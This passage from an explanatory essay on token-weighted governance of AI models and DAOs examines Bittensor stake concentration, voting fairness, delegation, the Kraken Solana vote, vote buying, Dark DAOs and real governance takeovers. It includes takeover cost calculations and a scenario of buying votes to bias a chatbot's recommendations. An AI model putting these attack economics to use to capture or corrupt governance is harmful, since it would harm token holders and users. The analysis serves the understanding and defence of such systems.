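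Control would be more concentrated than it looks if one person owned several wallets. However, a single validator's stake may come from many delegators, who could leave if they noticed the validator abusing their trust. Larger and older subnets were generally less concentrated, but in a few of the largest, under 1% of wallets could still control the subnet.

Lui and Sun also compared stake, reward and performance. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

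| Correlation | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |

They conclude that Bittensor rewards wealth much more than quality. For validators, stake and reward are strongly linked because the formulas make pay proportional to stake. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether you think of validators as workers or investors.

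The result for miners is more surprising because the formula for a miner's pay doesn't include the miner's own stake. Lui and Sun interpret the result to mean that stake drives earnings, but the causation could also run the other way. Maymin notes that miners and validators often stake their earnings in the same subnet, so successful miners would end up with more stake even if stake didn't increase their earnings.

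I would be more cautious still about "performance".

For miners, the measure is "trust", which Bittensor defines as the fraction of a miner's stake-weighted score that remains after clipping. In the first example, A's trust is 0.26 divided by 0.41, or 0.63. A poor miner to whom every validator gives 0.01 has a trust of 1 and rightly earns almost nothing. A weak correlation between trust and reward therefore doesn't show that good work went unpaid. Showing that would require testing the miners' work independently of the validators.

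The same problem affects one of Lui and Sun's remedies, basing miners' pay partly or wholly on trust. Recalculating past rewards entirely from trust raised the correlation between trust and reward by up to 0.36 and nearly eliminated the correlation between stake and reward. But it would also pay miners for being uncontroversial, so the weak miner whom everybody rates at 0.01 would be paid very well.

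### The Dynamic TAO change and later evidence

Lui and Sun's data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides new tokens between subnets. Until then, the 64 validators with the most stake scored the subnets, and those scores determined each subnet's share. This was the closest Bittensor came to a stake-weighted vote on which kinds of AI deserved support.

The new system, Dynamic TAO, replaced that committee with a market. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy and sell for TAO, Bittensor's main token, through a pool. The pool is a smart contract that holds both tokens and sets the price as its amount of TAO divided by its amount of the subnet's token. The contract keeps the product of the two amounts constant. For example, if a pool holds 1,000 TAO and 10,000 subnet tokens, the price is 0.1 TAO. Somebody who adds 100 TAO receives about 909 subnet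 tokens, and the price rises 21%, to 0.121 TAO. In a pool ten times as large, the same purchase would raise the price by only 2%.

At first, a subnet's share of new TAO depended on its token's price. In November 2025, Bittensor switched to rewarding subnets for net inflows of TAO, and Learn Bittensor reports that it returned to a price-based rule in June 2026. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, points out that both rules create a feedback loop, since subnets that attract capital receive more new tokens. Investors have a reason to look for subnets that do useful work, but also to buy whatever they expect other investors to buy.

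Under Dynamic TAO, Yuma Consensus still determines pay within each subnet, but what counts as stake has changed. A validator's weight now combines the subnet's own tokens with staked TAO, which is multiplied by 0.18 according to Bittensor's *Emissions*. Large TAO holders therefore keep some influence across subnets, while someone interested in a single subnet can gain influence there by buying its token.

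This could have made control of subnets either more or less concentrated. Maymin's data cover all 128 subnets up to March 2026, but he studied the tokens' returns and didn't measure how many holders it takes to control each subnet. TAO Daily's *Taoswap Introduces New Subnet Indices to Measure Decentralization in Bittensor* reports that it would take 64 holders to reach a majority of the stake in one subnet, Bitcast. That is far more than three to five wallets, but the article presents Bitcast as a standout, and there seems to be no survey of the other subnets since the change.

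## Whether voting power in proportion to tokens is fair

Oh and colleagues write, in almost the same words, that tying ownership to each member's stake gives "fair sharing of the rewards" and that tying alignment to stake combines members' values fairly. The claim about rewards is easy to accept, since somebody who paid for 40% of a chatbot can reasonably expect 40% of what it earns. The claim about values needs further argument, because the chatbot's answers also affect people who paid nothing for it.

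### Four standards of fairness

Suppose the hundred owners' chatbot becomes popular and they sell some of their tokens. It now has 5 million users and 3,000 token holders, whose tokens are worth $100 million in total. The holders are voting on whether the chatbot should try to keep people talking by ending every answer with a question and sending reminders to users who stay away. They expect this to raise revenue by a fifth. About 50,000 users already spend several hours a day with the chatbot, and the change would make some of them lose sleep or see less of their friends.

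Most elections give each person an equal vote, but someone first has to decide who can vote. If only token holders vote, most would probably welcome the extra revenue. If users vote too, the holders have 0.06% of the votes, but heavy users are still only 1% of the electorate. The other users could outvote them because they like the reminders or don't much care.

Token-weighted voting follows a different standard, under which voters get a say in proportion to the money they have at risk. If all the tokens are worth $100 million, a fund that holds 30% of them has $30 million at risk and gets 30% of the votes. Someone who uses the model heavily but holds no tokens gets no vote.

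Giving people votes in proportion to their contribution would favour the engineers who built the chatbot and the people who wrote its sample answers. Users would also have a claim if the chatbot learned from their conversations. But it is hard to measure who contributed what, and it isn't obvious that writing excellent maths examples should entitle someone to decide how a chatbot treats lonely people.

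Finally, people could have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them. The heavy users and their families would have the most influence, including relatives who have never used the chatbot. This is probably the most attractive standard in principle for this decision, but it is also the hardest to apply, because somebody would have to estimate the effects before the vote and voters would have a reason to exaggerate them.

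| Standard | Who has the most say | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal say, holders only | 3,000 holders, equally | Keep people talking |
| Equal say, users included | Ordinary users | Unclear |
| Money at risk | The largest holders | Keep people talking |
| Contribution | Engineers and writers of sample answers | Unclear |
| Effect on the person | Heavy users and their families | Probably no reminders |

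The standards would roughly agree in a small club whose members all used the chatbot, helped to build it and held similar numbers of tokens. They also differ less when a decision is mainly about money, such as how to invest the holders' joint funds, because the people with the most at risk are also the people most affected. Allen and colleagues describe choosing a model's values as a problem that requires input from varied stakeholders, which a vote limited to token holders doesn't provide.

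### The shareholder analogy

The first premise of the argument for voting by stake is that members who hold more tokens have more reason to want a good outcome. The best case for this premise is the comparison with shareholders. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) calls token-weighted voting "a close analogue to shareholder voting in corporations". Shareholders get what remains after a company has paid its workers, suppliers and lenders, so they bear the first losses if it does badly.

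Token holders bear losses too. If a scandal halves the price of the chatbot's tokens, somebody with $40,000 in tokens loses $20,000, while somebody with $400 loses $200. The larger holder therefore has much more reason to read the safety reports before voting. If each holder had one vote, the result might depend mostly on people with little reason to pay attention. Token weighting also lets an outsider who thinks the chatbot is badly run buy enough tokens to improve it, and profit if they are right.

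However, all of this gives holders a reason to care about the token's price, which is different from users' welfare. The reminders could raise the price while making heavy users' lives worse. An advocate could reply that a chatbot that treats its users badly will lose them, which will lower the price. This reply is strong for harms that users notice and blame on the chatbot, such as wrong answers, but weaker for harms that build up slowly or that users enjoy at the time.

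Some harms also fall on people who hold no tokens. Companies can likewise harm people who own no shares, but customers can sue a company and regulators can fine it. Shareholders rarely vote on how a product should behave. They mostly elect directors, who have legal duties when making those decisions. A token holder who votes directly on a chatbot's answers may have no comparable duty, and 3,000 anonymous holders in many countries would be harder to sue than one company.

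Users could protect themselves by buying a majority of the tokens, which would take just over $10 from each of the 5 million users if their purchases didn't raise the price. But each user has little reason to spend $10 on votes that make no difference unless millions of others do the same.

The size of a holding is also a poor guide to how much a loss would hurt. Suppose the person with $40,000 of tokens is worth $4 million, and the person with $400 of tokens is worth $2,000. The richer holder has a hundred times as many votes but is risking 1% of their wealth, while the poorer one is risking 20%. An advocate could answer that the premise is about attention, and that a possible loss of $20,000 justifies a day's research even for a rich person. That is plausible, but it suggests only that large holders will be better informed. Well-informed people still disagree about assisted dying, and having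 more money at risk doesn't make one side's values better.

The premise therefore supports stake-weighted voting best when a good outcome simply means a more valuable token, and much less when the vote is about values.

### Share of the votes and power over the result

Someone who thinks votes should be based on money at risk still has a reason to object to token-weighted voting, because a member's power can differ greatly from their share of the votes. Suppose three members hold 45, 35 and 20 tokens, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. Any two members can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so the member with 20 tokens has as much power as the member with 45. If the holdings are 51, 29 and 20, the largest holder decides every vote.

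The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, list every group of members with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without them. Member i's index is

βᵢ = ηᵢ / Σⱼ ηⱼ,

where ηᵢ is the number of winning groups to which member i is critical, and the sum covers all the members.

With holdings of 45, 35 and 20, the winning groups are the three pairs and the trio. Each member is critical to two of the pairs, and nobody is critical to the trio, so each member's index is 2/6, or a third.

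| Holdings | Votes needed | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 35, 20 | More than half | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 51, 29, 20 | More than half | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 45, 35, 20 | Two thirds | 50%, 50%, 0% |

When three members hold 45%, 35% and 20% of the tokens, a two-thirds rule leaves the smallest holder with no power, although people often favour such a rule because it protects minorities. The two larger holders can win without the smallest, and even the largest and smallest together hold only 65%, just short of two thirds.

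A large holder gains the most power when the other holders are small and scattered. Suppose one member holds 400 of 1,000 tokens and 600 others hold one each. With 40% of the tokens, the large holder has an index of almost 100%, because in nearly all the ways the 600 could divide, neither side has a majority without the large holder. The index counts every grouping as equally likely, as if the small holders voted at random. If all 600 delegated their votes to one person, that person would outvote the large holder every time.

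### Who decides in DAOs

Real DAOs seem to have both concentrated holdings and scattered small holders. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier cite several studies that found highly concentrated voting power and low participation, but they also cite evidence that holders who could change a result rarely do. Bittensor's subnets are an extreme case of concentrated stake.

Blockchain records show how few accounts vote. Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, collected the full voting history of several large DAOs up to June 2025. Dividing the votes by the number of proposals gives these averages:

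| DAO | What it runs | Proposals | Votes cast | Votes per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | A token exchange | 87 | 55,776 | 641 |
| ENS | Readable names for accounts | 42 | 6,644 | 158 |
| Compound | A lending service | 393 | 16,812 | 43 |
| Nouns | Auctions of digital art | 794 | 24,877 | 31 |

These averages somewhat understate participation, because members cancelled some proposals and one delegate can vote on behalf of thousands of people. At ENS, holders chose or changed a delegate 119,781 times, but an average of only 158 accounts voted on each proposal. The system depends heavily on how well delegates represent the holders who chose them.

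Delegates often represent token holders badly, according to Messias and Ide. They gathered discussions from the forums of 14 DAOs and linked forum names to blockchain accounts where they could. They used a language model to identify each person's priorities, such as security or openness about spending, and compared these with the delegates' past behaviour. They found that delegations were "frequently misaligned with token holders' expressed priorities". The evidence on any one holder is limited, because in eight of the 14 forums at least half of the users had posted only once. People who post are probably also more engaged than the typical holder.

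The way people find delegates may explain part of the mismatch. Many holders use Tally, a website that lists the most powerful delegates first by default. Delegates near the top attract more votes, which keeps them near the top. Messias and Ide would rather match holders with delegates who share their priorities, much as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat quiz matches voters with parties. They also cite research that found that delegates on Uniswap with few tokens of their own, and those with ties to major venture capital firms, attracted a disproportionate share of delegations. The premise that voters have their own money at risk doesn't apply to delegates with few tokens, though they may still be excellent representatives.

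The person who writes a proposal has influence too. Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier studied 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on the Snapshot platform from 2020 to 2023. An option that the proposer voted for received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar option. Options that expressed approval gained 27.1 points, and options at the top of the list gained 7.7.

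Proposal authors' own tokens explain only part of their advantage. Among proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's tokens reduced the gap from 45.6 points to 29.7. The remaining gap came from other voters, who can normally see the author's name, the author's vote and the running total. Some may follow the author, while others may agree for their own reasons, since authors often discuss a proposal beforehand and drop it if it looks unpopular. The study can't separate these explanations. The gap was smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points.

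Company managers have a similar advantage. Their proposals rarely fail, and they win close shareholder votes more often than chance would predict. DAOs were meant to remove managers, but among the chatbot's owners, whoever writes the question about assisted dying, lists the possible answers and votes early could have more influence on the result than a member with many more tokens.

### Kraken and the Solana vote

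In August 2026 a large exchange changed its vote on a proposal at Solana, a major blockchain, and the proposal passed by a third of a percentage point. Stake weighting should be easiest to defend in a case like this, because the vote was about money. Solana creates new tokens to reward people who stake, and the proposal would make the rate of creation fall faster. Supporters hoped this would make the token scarcer, but stakers would earn less.

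In March 2025, Solana's validators rejected an earlier plan to cut these rewards. More than 60% of small validators opposed it and 60% of large ones supported it, according to FXStreet's *Solana inflation reform effort fails on dramatic final voting day* (2025). Many small validators feared losing revenue. Helius' *Solana Governance* describes validators as elected representatives of the people who delegate stake to them, but in this vote the validators were deciding on their own income. Helius also notes that stake delegated by the Solana Foundation, about 10% of the total, could have reversed the result.

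By 2026, Solana stakers could cast their own votes. Solana's *Governance FAQ* explains that validators vote on behalf of their stakers by default, but a staker can override the validator for their own portion of the stake. According to Chainflow's *How Staker Override Works on Solana, and Why You Should Use It*, most validators opposed giving stakers a vote when the question first came up in 2023. Chainflow, itself a validator, was in the minority that supported it.

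The August proposal needed the support of two thirds of the stake that took part. The Defiant's *Solana Validators Approve Doubling Disinflation in First Governance Vote* reports that the exchange Kraken ran a validator with 8.9 million SOL and voted all of it against the proposal. Hours before the vote closed, Kraken switched about 8.1 million SOL to vote in favor. Solana Compass adds that Kraken had supported the proposal before opposing it. A smaller Kraken validator, with 3.3 million SOL, voted against throughout.

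The Defiant concludes that Kraken's final switch didn't decide the result, but its calculation leaves out abstentions. Solana's rules count them as participation:

| Millions of SOL | For | Against | Abstain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded result | 176.3 | 66.2 | 20.6 | 67.0% |
| Without Kraken's switch | 168.2 | 74.2 | 20.6 | 63.9% |

The threshold was 66.67%, so the proposal would have failed if Kraken had kept its original vote and everybody else had voted as they did. Another proposal in the same round supports this reading of the rule. It fell short even though about 74% of the stake that took a side was in favour, or 53.9% with abstentions included.

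Much of the stake in Kraken's validators presumably belonged to its customers. Kraken's co-chief executive, Arjun Sethi, said after the vote that "Custodians should be conduits, not voices", according to Solana Compass. Kraken split its larger validator's final vote 90.34% to 9.66%. The split might reflect some customers' wishes, but neither outlet mentions a customer poll.

In theory, the customers could have overruled the exchange, as Solana Compass' *Kraken Votes No on Both Supply Proposals, Pushing SGP-0002 Below the Threshold* pointed out while voting was still open. But stakers have to cast an override from their own stake account, and people who leave their tokens with an exchange often don't have one. So the exchange votes while they bear the losses if a decision goes badly, even though the first premise assumes that voters bear the losses themselves.

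Kraken was one of several large voters acting at least partly for other people. The validators of five companies, Figment, Helius, Kraken, Jupiter and Everstake, held about 28% of the participating stake, although there were 1,326 voters. Turnout was high, at 60.7% of eligible stake, but that figure includes tokens whose owners may not have known about the vote.

The margin was so small that voters other than Kraken could also have changed the result. Any supporter with more than about 0.9 million SOL could have defeated the proposal by switching sides. A group of 212 stakers, who held 2.81 million SOL between them, cast their own votes while their validators didn't vote. EconoTimes' *Solana Governance Vote Backs Faster Disinflation After Bug Fix* reports that an earlier version of the voting software could have left out these stakers' ballots. The security firm Asymmetric Research found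 the flaw in July, and the fix took effect three weeks before voting began. The firm estimates that without those ballots, support would have been 66.65% and the proposal would have failed.

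## Buying, borrowing and coercing votes

At Kraken, votes became separated from financial risk because customers had left their tokens with the exchange. People can also separate the two deliberately. *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2021), describes a governance token as combining an economic interest in a project with a vote on how to run it. Projects combine these rights so that the people who make a decision also bear its financial consequences. Buterin objects that the two rights are easy to separate.

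His simplest example is a smart contract in which holders deposit their tokens. Each depositor gets a receipt that they can exchange for the tokens at any time, so they still gain or lose as the price changes. Every day, the contract auctions off the right to vote with the deposited tokens and shares the proceeds among the depositors.

### Why a small holder would sell

Suppose 250,000 people each hold $400 of the popular chatbot's tokens, which are worth $100 million in total. A buyer wants enough votes to pass a proposal that would halve the token's price, costing each holder $200. If a single vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the result, selling it costs the holder 20 cents on average, so an offer of $1 is five times the expected loss.

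The sale costs the other holders far more, because it adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance that together they lose $50 million, an expected cost of $50,000. A buyer who paid $1 each to just over half the holders would spend about $125,000, and everyone who took the money would end up $199 worse off.

In Buterin's notation, D is the harm to each holder, p is the chance that one vote decides the result, and B is the bribe. A selfish holder accepts if B > D × p. With N holders, the expected harm to the whole group is N × D × p, so a bribe between D × p and N × D × p is worth taking for each holder even though it leaves the group worse off. Once most holders seem likely to sell, p falls further and the remaining votes become even cheaper.

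Someone with $40 million of the tokens would be much harder to bribe, because their vote probably matters and they could lose $20 million. Buterin thought concentrated ownership, loyalty within close-knit communities and a shortage of tokens to borrow made bribery rarer in 2021 than this argument would predict. He expected all three protections to weaken over time, and pointed out that DAOs can't become fairer unless ownership becomes less concentrated.

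### Ways to acquire votes

The most obvious way to gain votes is to buy tokens. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* warns that open trading may let "whales", or large holders, collect enough votes to make short-term gains at other members' expense. But a buyer also loses money if the token collapses. *Votes as buy orders*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how an attacker can cancel out this loss by also shorting the token, which means betting that its price will fall.

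Borrowing has a similar effect. The borrower puts up other assets as security, votes, and returns the same number of tokens, so the lender bears any fall in the price. Company shares have the same weakness. *A Review of DAO Governance* (2025) lists confusion over lent shares, and votes that don't match economic interests, among the flaws of corporate voting that blockchains could address. That seems optimistic, because a ledger shows which account holds a token but not whether its owner has bet against it elsewhere.

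An attacker can also pay token holders for their votes without ever holding the tokens. This is an established business at Curve, an exchange for stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value). Curve's voters decide which of its trading pools receive newly created tokens, and projects pay these voters through a service called Votium to direct more tokens to their own pools. *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan, 2023) puts the payments at $248 million up to March 2023. After the first eight rounds, a pool's share of the payments and its share of the votes had a correlation of 0.99. Voters who simply sought the highest payment per vote would produce this pattern.

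Delegates may be better targets than token holders because a delegate who owns few tokens loses little if the price falls but may vote on behalf of thousands of people.

| Method | Who votes | Who loses if the token's price falls |
|---|---|---|
| Buying tokens | Attacker | Attacker |
| Buying and shorting | Attacker | Mostly whoever took the other side of the bet |
| Borrowing | Attacker | Lender |
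| Paying holders | Holders, as instructed | Holders |
| Paying delegates | Delegates, as instructed | Holders who delegated |

Some people may sell their votes without realising it. *Votes as buy orders* gives the example of an exchange that pays interest on deposits of a governance token and uses the deposited tokens to vote for its own benefit. The interest is in effect a bribe, but to the depositor the arrangement looks like an ordinary savings account.

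### Dark DAOs

Ordinary bribery requires some trust. The voter may take the money and vote as they like, the briber may refuse to pay, and either may reveal the deal. A Dark DAO is software that would remove these risks by paying people if and only if they vote as directed, and by hiding who took part. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) presents a working prototype for buying votes in DAOs on Ethereum. The prototype relies on a second blockchain, Oasis Sapphire, whose computers use special hardware to keep a program's data secret.

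Austgen and colleagues didn't consider Dark DAOs a threat at the time, because voting power was so concentrated that a briber could approach a few large holders directly. They were concerned about what would happen if DAOs spread power more widely. A briber would then have to deal with many people, which a Dark DAO makes practical. They also argue that a given number of tokens is cheaper to corrupt when split among many small holders, for the same reason that the $400 holder sells for $1.

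*B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping group, simulated bribery in a vote with 452 participants at ApeCoin, another DAO. The cheapest strategy it found paid only 29 people, all among the largest voters. This is probably compatible with the earlier result. Small holders may be cheaper to bribe per token, but in a DAO with very unequal holdings they don't own enough tokens to change the outcome.

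### Four takeovers

In April 2022, an attacker borrowed a controlling stake in Beanstalk, a DAO that ran a stablecoin, and voted to send himself $182 million from its treasury. He used flash loans, which Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026) describes as loans taken out and repaid within a single blockchain transaction. They require no security, because the whole transaction is cancelled if the borrower doesn't repay. Beanstalk's rules let the attacker vote with tokens he had held for only a moment, and its contracts carried out the result at once.

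More recently, in July 2026, attackers bought up votes in BonkDAO and took $20 million from it, according to *Скупили голоса — украли $20 миллионов. Хакеры обманули систему голосования в BonkDAO* (Antipov, 2026). The project's token lost only 7% of its value, so anyone who had bought it to vote would have kept most of their money.

In August 2026, an attacker spent about $951 on the governance tokens of Term Labs, a lending project. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026) reports that this was enough to control votes over the project's investment vaults and take roughly $8.5 million, almost 9,000 times the outlay. Control cost so little because few people traded the tokens. The attacker didn't exploit a software bug.

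The following month, an attacker spent $20,200 on tokens of Neutron, a blockchain that had been in maintenance mode since June. White explains in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that the tokens carried enough votes to take over two applications holding $9.5 million. The operators paused Neutron, and validators then paused the connected Cosmos Hub blockchain for about a day. The validators moved many of the stolen tokens out of the attacker's account and into a wallet controlled by a group of companies, but $1.8 million had already gone. Pausing the ledger and seizing the tokens limited the damage, though blockchains are supposed to make both impossible.

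### When a takeover pays

A takeover is profitable if

G > A + L,

where G is the attacker's gain from control, A is what they spend on votes and can't recover, and L is the fall in value of any tokens they still own. A includes fees, interest, bribes and the extra cost of buying in a rising market. In Basis Desk's example, an attacker pays $5.1 million for 51% of a project's tokens and takes its $50 million treasury. Even if the tokens become worthless, the attacker makes $44.9 million.

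That example leaves out how buying tokens raises their price. In a pool like those of Bittensor's subnets, buying half of the pool's tokens costs twice their value at the starting price, and buying 90% costs ten times their value at that price. The price increase offers little protection if the starting price is close to zero, as at Term Labs.

Attackers also rarely need 51% of the tokens. Austgen and colleagues calculate that if half of a DAO's tokens aren't used to vote and the voters favour a proposal by two to one, someone with 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it.

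Suppose 20% of the chatbot's tokens normally vote. An attacker who expects all of those voters to object needs slightly more than 20% of the tokens, worth about $20 million at the original price. Buying them drives up the price, so the attacker pays $24 million. If the price then falls to half its original level, the tokens are worth $10 million and the attack has cost $14 million. Robbing the treasury is profitable only if it holds more than $14 million.

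### When the prize is a model

Allen and colleagues expect vote buying to carry over to any DAO that governs AI. Nobody seems to have documented a takeover aimed at a model's behaviour, so applying the condition to one is speculative. But both sides of the condition would probably change in the attacker's favour.

The gain could come from outside the token system. A company that sells sleeping pills might want the chatbot to recommend them. If 1% of the chatbot's 5 million users spent $300 on the pills in the first year, the company would take in $15 million, more than the $14 million cost of the attack. A political party or a foreign government might pay much more to influence the chatbot's answers before an election. Buying votes for an outside benefit is already normal at Curve, where Frax, a stablecoin issuer, paid almost half of Votium's bribes to direct rewards to pools for its own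 coin.

The loss on the tokens could also be much smaller. Members notice an empty treasury at once, but they might take months to notice that a chatbot has started recommending one brand of pill slightly more often. If the price doesn't fall in the meantime, the attacker can sell the tokens again, reducing the cost from $14 million to about $4 million. The price might even rise if the deal brings in revenue. A model could also stay popular after its token had collapsed, just as Neutron's applications still held millions of dollars when votes over them cost very little.

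However, someone who wants to change a model must keep control through retraining and release, while a thief needs it only for a moment. The enforcement gap also helps here, because the people who train the model could refuse to carry out a suspicious vote.

### Snapshots, lock-ups and delays

Many DAOs now count the tokens that each account held at a fixed time before voting began, using a record called a snapshot. This prevents people from voting with flash loans, because the borrower has to repay within the same transaction and so holds none of the borrowed tokens when the snapshot is taken. It doesn't stop anyone from buying tokens in advance or borrowing them for a week. It also creates a new way to separate votes from financial risk, because Ana could sell all 400 of her tokens just after the snapshot and still cast 400 votes.

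A lock-up prevents that by making voters keep their tokens. At Curve, a holder who locks *a* tokens for time *t* receives *a* × *t*/*t*_max votes, where *t*_max is four years. A hundred tokens carry 100 votes if locked for four years and 25 if locked for one. Lloyd and colleagues found that holders had locked 46% of the tokens, with an average of 3.5 years still to run, so the rule did encourage long commitments.

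But Curve is also where Votium's customers spent $248 million on votes. The lock-up kept holders from selling their tokens, but they could still sell their votes. Many also got around the lock-up through Convex, a service that locks tokens for its members and gives them claims they can trade. Convex held 45% of all the locked tokens. A lock-up on a chatbot's voting tokens would make it more expensive to acquire them briefly to swing a vote, but it wouldn't stop a pill company from renting votes from holders who planned to stay for years anyway.

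A delay between a vote and its execution gives members time to react. Basis Desk puts the usual delay at between a day and a week. In August 2026, the exchange Binance spotted a suspicious proposal aimed at a DAO's $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours to go, according to Faridi (2026) in *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*. The delay was useful because an outside company was watching.

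Buterin suggests a slower design for systems that depend on reported prices. Token holders elect 13 price providers but can replace only one a week, so users have about six weeks to leave before an attacker controls the majority. The chatbot's owners could use the same method to elect the people who approve its training data. That would protect users who follow the elections, but few people check who approves a chatbot's training data before using it.

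### Vetoes and forks

A security council can cancel a vote that looks like fraud or a takeover. This works well against theft, since hardly anyone will defend sending the treasury to a stranger. A purchased vote on a model's values is harder to identify. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026) studied 230,000 DAO votes and found that voters who oppose the status quo will pay significantly more for voting power. Some of those buyers may be attackers and others reformers, and a council that had to tell them apart would be deciding which values the model may have.

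Buterin's alternative is a fork, in which users copy the whole system and carry on without the attackers. In the copy, they can destroy any tokens used to vote for the attack, even if the owners had lent them out or sold their votes. This would make individual holders responsible for how their votes are used, and the $400 holder would no longer sell their votes for $1 if the sale put all $400 at risk. But the users making the fork have to agree on what counts as an attack, and they could punish an unpopular opinion in the same way. They would also need a copy of the model's weights and the computers to run the model.

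### Secret ballots

Bribery and coercion depend on knowing how people voted. DAO ballots are usually public, or become public when voting ends, so an employer who paid staff partly in tokens could check each person's vote. Milder pressure already exists. Austgen and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO participants described voting with influential members to protect their reputations. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Buterin still considered token voting vulnerable to capture and recommended privacy tools as part of the answer.

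When votes have different weights, the totals can reveal how people voted even if the ballots are secret. If a secret vote among the hundred owners ended 700 to 300, Ana's 400 tokens must be among the 700. The totals can expose smaller holders too, because balances often run to 18 decimal places and there may be only one way to divide the voters that produces the exact totals.

Breckenridge and colleagues treated the public ballots on 3,844 proposals from 31 DAOs as secret and tried to recover them from the totals and each voter's weight. They identified at least one person's vote in 81% of the proposals and every vote in 29%. They recovered every vote in 90% of the proposals with 45 voters or fewer.

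The proposed remedy is to publish slightly inaccurate totals, usually within 10% of the truth, while always naming the correct winner. This makes bribes less reliable. A holder now sells if α × B > D × p, where α is how much obeying the briber raises the chance of being paid. With public ballots α is 1, which gives Buterin's condition. If the inaccurate totals reduce α to 0.1, a holder who would have sold for anything over 20 cents now needs more than $2.

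In simulations based on 3,582 proposals, blurring the totals raised the cost of bribery by an average factor of only 1.5, and publishing only the winner raised it by 2.9. The effect was small mainly because ownership was concentrated, and no tally can hide the choice of someone who holds most of the votes. Where at least five voters would have had to switch sides to change the result, the factors were 4.1 and 14.2. Secrecy therefore protects best in the DAOs where Austgen and colleagues expect votes to be cheapest. But Breckenridge and colleagues assume that voters can't prove to a briber how they voted, and a Dark DAO, which pays voters only if they vote as instructed, would violate that assumption.

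## Voting rules that weaken large holders

Secret ballots give little protection when one member holds most of the votes. A voting rule can also give large holders fewer votes per token, but any such rule is vulnerable to a large holder posing as many small holders.

### Why only proportional weight is safe from splitting

Suppose a member's voting weight is some function f of the tokens in their account. Splitting a + b tokens between two accounts makes no difference only if

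f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b).

If the left side is smaller, members gain by splitting their tokens between accounts. If it is larger, they gain by pooling them.

This equation requires voting weight to be proportional to holdings, as long as more tokens never mean fewer votes. For example, if one token carries one vote, two tokens must carry two votes and three must carry three. Half a token must carry half a vote, because two halves make a whole, and the same reasoning applies to every other fraction.

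Square-root weighting, a popular way to favour small holders, breaks the equation. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes if they keep them in one account. If they spread them over a hundred accounts, each account holds 100 tokens and gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, spreading tokens equally over k accounts multiplies the votes by √k. Other rules react to the same trick as follows:

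| Rule | Votes for 10,000 tokens in one account | Votes if spread over 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Square root | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proportional, capped at 500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Conviction, after 43 days | 6,321 | 6,321 |
| One vote per account | 1 | 100 |

Square-root weighting can even increase the power of the large holders it is meant to restrain. Suppose the 98 owners other than Ana and Ben hold equal shares of their 450 tokens. If everyone uses one account, Ana's 400 tokens give her 20 votes, Ben's 150 give him about 12, and the others have 210 between them, so Ana's share falls from 40% to 8%. But if only Ana splits her tokens across 400 accounts, one in each, she has 400 votes, or 64% of the total, a majority she didn't have under the proportional rule. She could gain still more votes by using more accounts, since most tokens can be divided into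 tiny fractions.

The second premise of the argument for stake was that it makes fake identities costly. Under proportional voting, fake identities are cheap, but splitting tokens among them doesn't add votes. Requiring a minimum deposit for each identity would make them costly, but it wouldn't help small holders much. If every account with 10 tokens gets one vote, Ana can fill 40 accounts, and votes are again roughly proportional to tokens. So stake protects against Sybil attacks only if influence is proportional to wealth. A community that considers this unfair has to find out which accounts belong to the same person.

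### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting gives each member the same number of credits to use across several questions, and casting n votes on one question takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. People often call square-root weighting "quadratic voting" too, but it is a different rule.

The aim is to let people show how much they care. Suppose each of the hundred owners has 100 credits for four questions about the chatbot. An owner who spends 25 credits on each question gets 5 votes on each. An owner who cares only about assisted dying can spend all 100 credits there and get 10 votes. If 34 owners do this and the 66 who oppose them spread their credits evenly, the 34 win by 340 votes to 330. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that ordinary comparisons of answers leave out this information about strength of feeling.

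Squaring works because each extra vote on a question takes two more credits than the one before. The second vote takes 3 credits, the third 5 and the fourth 7, so someone who cares twice as much about a question will cast roughly twice as many votes on it. If every vote took the same number of credits, people would tend to put all their credits on the question they cared about most.

If a community hands out credits per token instead of per person, a member with four times the tokens can buy only twice the votes on a question. This is equivalent to square-root weighting, so a holder can again gain votes by splitting tokens across several accounts.

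Even with verified identities, people can gain by cooperating. One owner who spends 100 credits on assisted dying gets 10 votes, but four owners who spend 25 credits each get 20 votes between them. The owner could therefore ask three others for help and support them on the other questions in return. In *Inclusive.AI*, Sharma, Kwon and colleagues accept that a black market in votes would be hard to suppress.

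### Caps on stake

A cap limits how much of any one account's stake counts. Lui and Sun tested caps on Bittensor's subnets, where a few wallets often held most of the stake. They compared caps at various percentiles with two other ways of shrinking large stakes: raising each stake to a power between 0.5 and 1, and taking its logarithm.

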